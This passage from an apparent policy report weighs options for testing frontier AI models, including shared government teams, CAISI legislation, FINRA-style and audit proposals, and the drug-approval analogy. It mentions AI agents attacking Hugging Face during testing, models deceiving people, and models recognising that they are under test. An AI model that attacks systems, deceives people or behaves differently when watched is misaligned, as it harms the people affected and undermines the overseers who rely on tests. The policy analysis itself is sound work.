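But in that comparison, the agencies have nobody to judge the results. If eight of the forty people work inside the agencies as reviewers, the shared team has 27 testers and can run about 30 tests, so pooling no longer has an advantage. It regains one if maintaining the tools and access takes more work than I have assumed. With five people on maintenance in each small team and eight in the shared one, the separate teams could together run 22 tests and the shared team 26.

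Computing for the 16 agent tests would cost about $1.7 million. Development could raise the total nearly sixfold, as it did in the *MAS-Guard* study, to about $9.5 million. Pooling might save the most money on development, because agencies could share that work. If a shared team avoided half of it, the saving would be about $4 million.

Separate teams would then cost between about $12 million and $20 million a year in total. That may be too little for the most advanced testing, since UK AISI's budget is as much as £660,000 per member of technical staff, although it also pays for other staff and computing. Still, ten people would cost the FTC less than 1% of its annual budget. Recruitment looks harder, since forty posts would equal a quarter of the federal listings for full-time AI jobs that Brookings counted between the start of 2025 and April 2026.

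### Bills on CAISI's funding and location

CAISI is the most likely home for a shared team, and Congress has been considering how much money to give it. On 25 June 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would establish CAISI in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill, called this "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire.

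Transformer attributes the $20 million figure to a House rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money separately. NIST (2026) planned in its 2027 budget request to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million, more than the bill would authorise. The $17 million increase would be roughly enough to pay for a shared team of forty. But NIST said it would use the money to speed up innovation and the worldwide adoption of American AI, not to test products for regulators. Congress was still working on 2027 spending in mid-November, when the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its funding bills.

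The AI Security and Innovation Act also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and either move to another part of the Commerce Department or become a separate agency within it. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State instead, partly because Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety. Energy has supercomputers and experience of national security work. But moving CAISI to any of these three departments might make matters worse for a bank supervisor or the FDA, because the department's own priorities would probably come first. Legally requiring CAISI to run some tests for sectoral regulators would help them more than moving it.

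*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### Who pays and who chooses in the private proposals

Private evaluators can offer higher salaries than the government and may already have the necessary skills. But they usually depend on the companies they test for money and for access to the models.

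Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published the most prominent private proposal on 14 July, a plan for an industry-funded standards body modelled on FINRA. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

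Within days, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering something similar, in a story carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). *报道：美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查*, a Chinese account by 杨, says that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the plan and that the new body would answer to the SEC. The plan did not specify what the body would test or what the SEC would do. The SEC knows how to oversee an industry body, but it has shown no sign that it can judge a test for biological weapons or deception.

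The draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026)), would use several private testers instead of one. CAISI would license "independent verification organisations" to audit frontier developers. Transformer reports that each developer would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also override many state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Most Democrats found the override too broad, which left the draft with almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

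Obernolte and Trahan then moved some of it into a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports it. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Congressman Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

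The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Fees from developers that opt in would fund the system. The federation says AI safety claims now rely entirely on tests by the developers or by vendors they select. This is exaggerated, given the work of UK AISI and CAISI, but it fairly describes much of the private market.

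Illinois has passed a law requiring large frontier developers there to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A federal law that overrode state rules could cancel those audits before they began.

| Route | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Who must act on a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA-style body | The industry | The body itself | Undecided |
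| Licensed verification organisations | Probably the developer | Probably the developer, from those with a licence | Nobody has to follow the auditor's recommendations |
| Evaluation clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse | None of its four main recommendations creates a duty to act |
| Illinois audits | Probably the developer | Probably the developer | A duty to have an audit does not by itself require a fix |

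Who chooses the tester may matter more than who pays. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so an auditor that upset one of them could lose much of its income. The clearinghouse addresses this because a developer could not replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. However, its fees are optional, so a developer that expected a bad result could stay out.

Nguyen and colleagues compare evaluators paid by developers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took money from the issuers whose bonds they rated. Under their proposal, industry could pay for shared testing tools but not for the work of defining "safe", and public interest organisations would run the tests. Developers would have to commit to funding and model access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. Public agencies have a similar problem with industry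 money. The AI Now Institute notes that the FDA takes fees from the companies it reviews and must regularly account to them for its budget, which gives them some leverage over it.

An industry body might also gradually become a government one. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) shows how this happened in finance. In 1934, Congress let stock exchanges largely govern themselves, with the SEC able to step in if needed. After self-regulation failed in several cases, Congress gave the SEC much more control in 1975. More recently, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. The Constitution limits how far Congress can give coercive power to private bodies, so a private body that could block a model would need close government supervision. That supervision would bring back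 some of the delay the private body was meant to avoid.

Frazier would instead attach a small private evaluator to each relevant agency, with CAISI setting minimum standards. One advantage is that test results would go to the agencies, which would keep the power to impose penalties or stop a release. But Frazier assumes that the agencies have the expertise to supervise these evaluators. They know their own fields, but there is little sign that they know how to test frontier models. Frazier's examples are cybersecurity and biology, but deception could arise in any field, so CAISI's minimum standards would probably have to cover it.

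Others disagree about how much private bodies should do. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator controlled by the White House. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, thinks that self-regulatory bodies can play only a narrow role and cannot replace public oversight. These views are compatible if private testers produce the evidence and public agencies decide how to act on it. That would require Congress to give sectoral regulators the right to see audits of the models behind the products they regulate.

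### Whether drug approval is a good model

Some people want the government to approve frontier models as the FDA approves drugs. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug approval works because the regulator requires a company to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. The regulator demands more evidence than the company would choose to collect, so the company tests more. The company also has a reason to behave well, since it will soon need approval for another product. That incentive should work on frontier developers too, because they release new models often.

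The system also depends on risks that a regulator can measure. Researchers know that many drugs can damage the liver, and they know how to detect the damage and estimate its probability. Regulators of frontier models may be unable to assign probabilities to the harms they know about, and may not have imagined others. Carpenter and Ezell compare tests in which people try to make a model misbehave to banks' stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

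A bank can count its agent's false statements about disputes, but a regulator could not estimate a general model's overall rate of deception in the same way, because nobody can list all the situations in which it might deceive someone. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, unlike a drug in a clinical trial.

Drug approval also depends on the regulator being able to see products as they are developed and tested. A company must register a drug with the FDA before testing it on people, and hospitals and outside scientists take part in the trials. An AI developer can train a model, test it and use it internally before any regulator knows it exists. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that the companies supplying computing power might notice large training runs, but training methods that need less computing power would make this harder.

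In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, so a regulator that approved models only at release would have acted too late. To prevent the attack, it would have needed some control over training or internal testing, which is much more intrusive than anything the FDA does to a finished device.

Even the FDA does not always get the tests it asks for. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. Any plan that accepts weaker evidence before release in return for monitoring afterwards runs the same risk.

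None of this makes approval impossible, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge. Better tests and a small number of large developers could make frontier AI more like the drug industry. Approval might also help produce better tests. The AI Now Institute points out that drug companies learned much more about how their products worked once they needed evidence to sell them. A developer that had to measure deception before releasing a model would have a strong reason to improve the measurements.

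### The case against any pre-approval

Critics think that the power to block a model would do more harm than the models themselves. Londoño (2026) makes this case in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Londoño expects the largest companies to gain influence over the agency that approves their products, so that new competitors face rules that suit established firms. The AI Now Institute, which wants stronger regulation, agrees that the FDA's requirements have hindered competition.

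Londoño also expects politicians to use approval to punish companies they dislike, and argues that the FDA has sometimes imposed extra reviews for political reasons. The danger is greater with AI because models produce speech, and an official with the power to delay a model over its safety could use it to delay one over its answers about politics. Companies would also face legal uncertainty, because they could not plan a release without knowing what the agency would count as safe.

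Delay also does harm. When an agency holds back a good chatbot for a year, the people whom the chatbot would have helped will probably never know, whereas the victims of a dangerous chatbot that the agency approved may complain. Officials therefore have more reason to fear approving a dangerous chatbot than delaying a good one.

Londoño nevertheless thinks the White House's informal approach may be worse than an FDA for AI. The FDA has to give technical reasons tied to specific risks, and Congress oversees it. When the government shut down access to Claude Fable 5, it had no public standard for a safe model and published no expert report. Anthropic had to negotiate in private. Londoño wants Congress to set narrow rules that cover only significant risks and limit what officials can do.

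The export controls on Fable showed that the political danger is real. But most of this case is against the power to block a release, and an agency can test a model without that power. The FTC could test a chatbot already on sale without delaying anyone, although it could still pick its targets unfairly. The objection about delay also depends on how long a review takes. Hassabis's 30-day review is short compared with a drug trial, but a developer that released six models a year, one after another, would have a model under review for about half the year.
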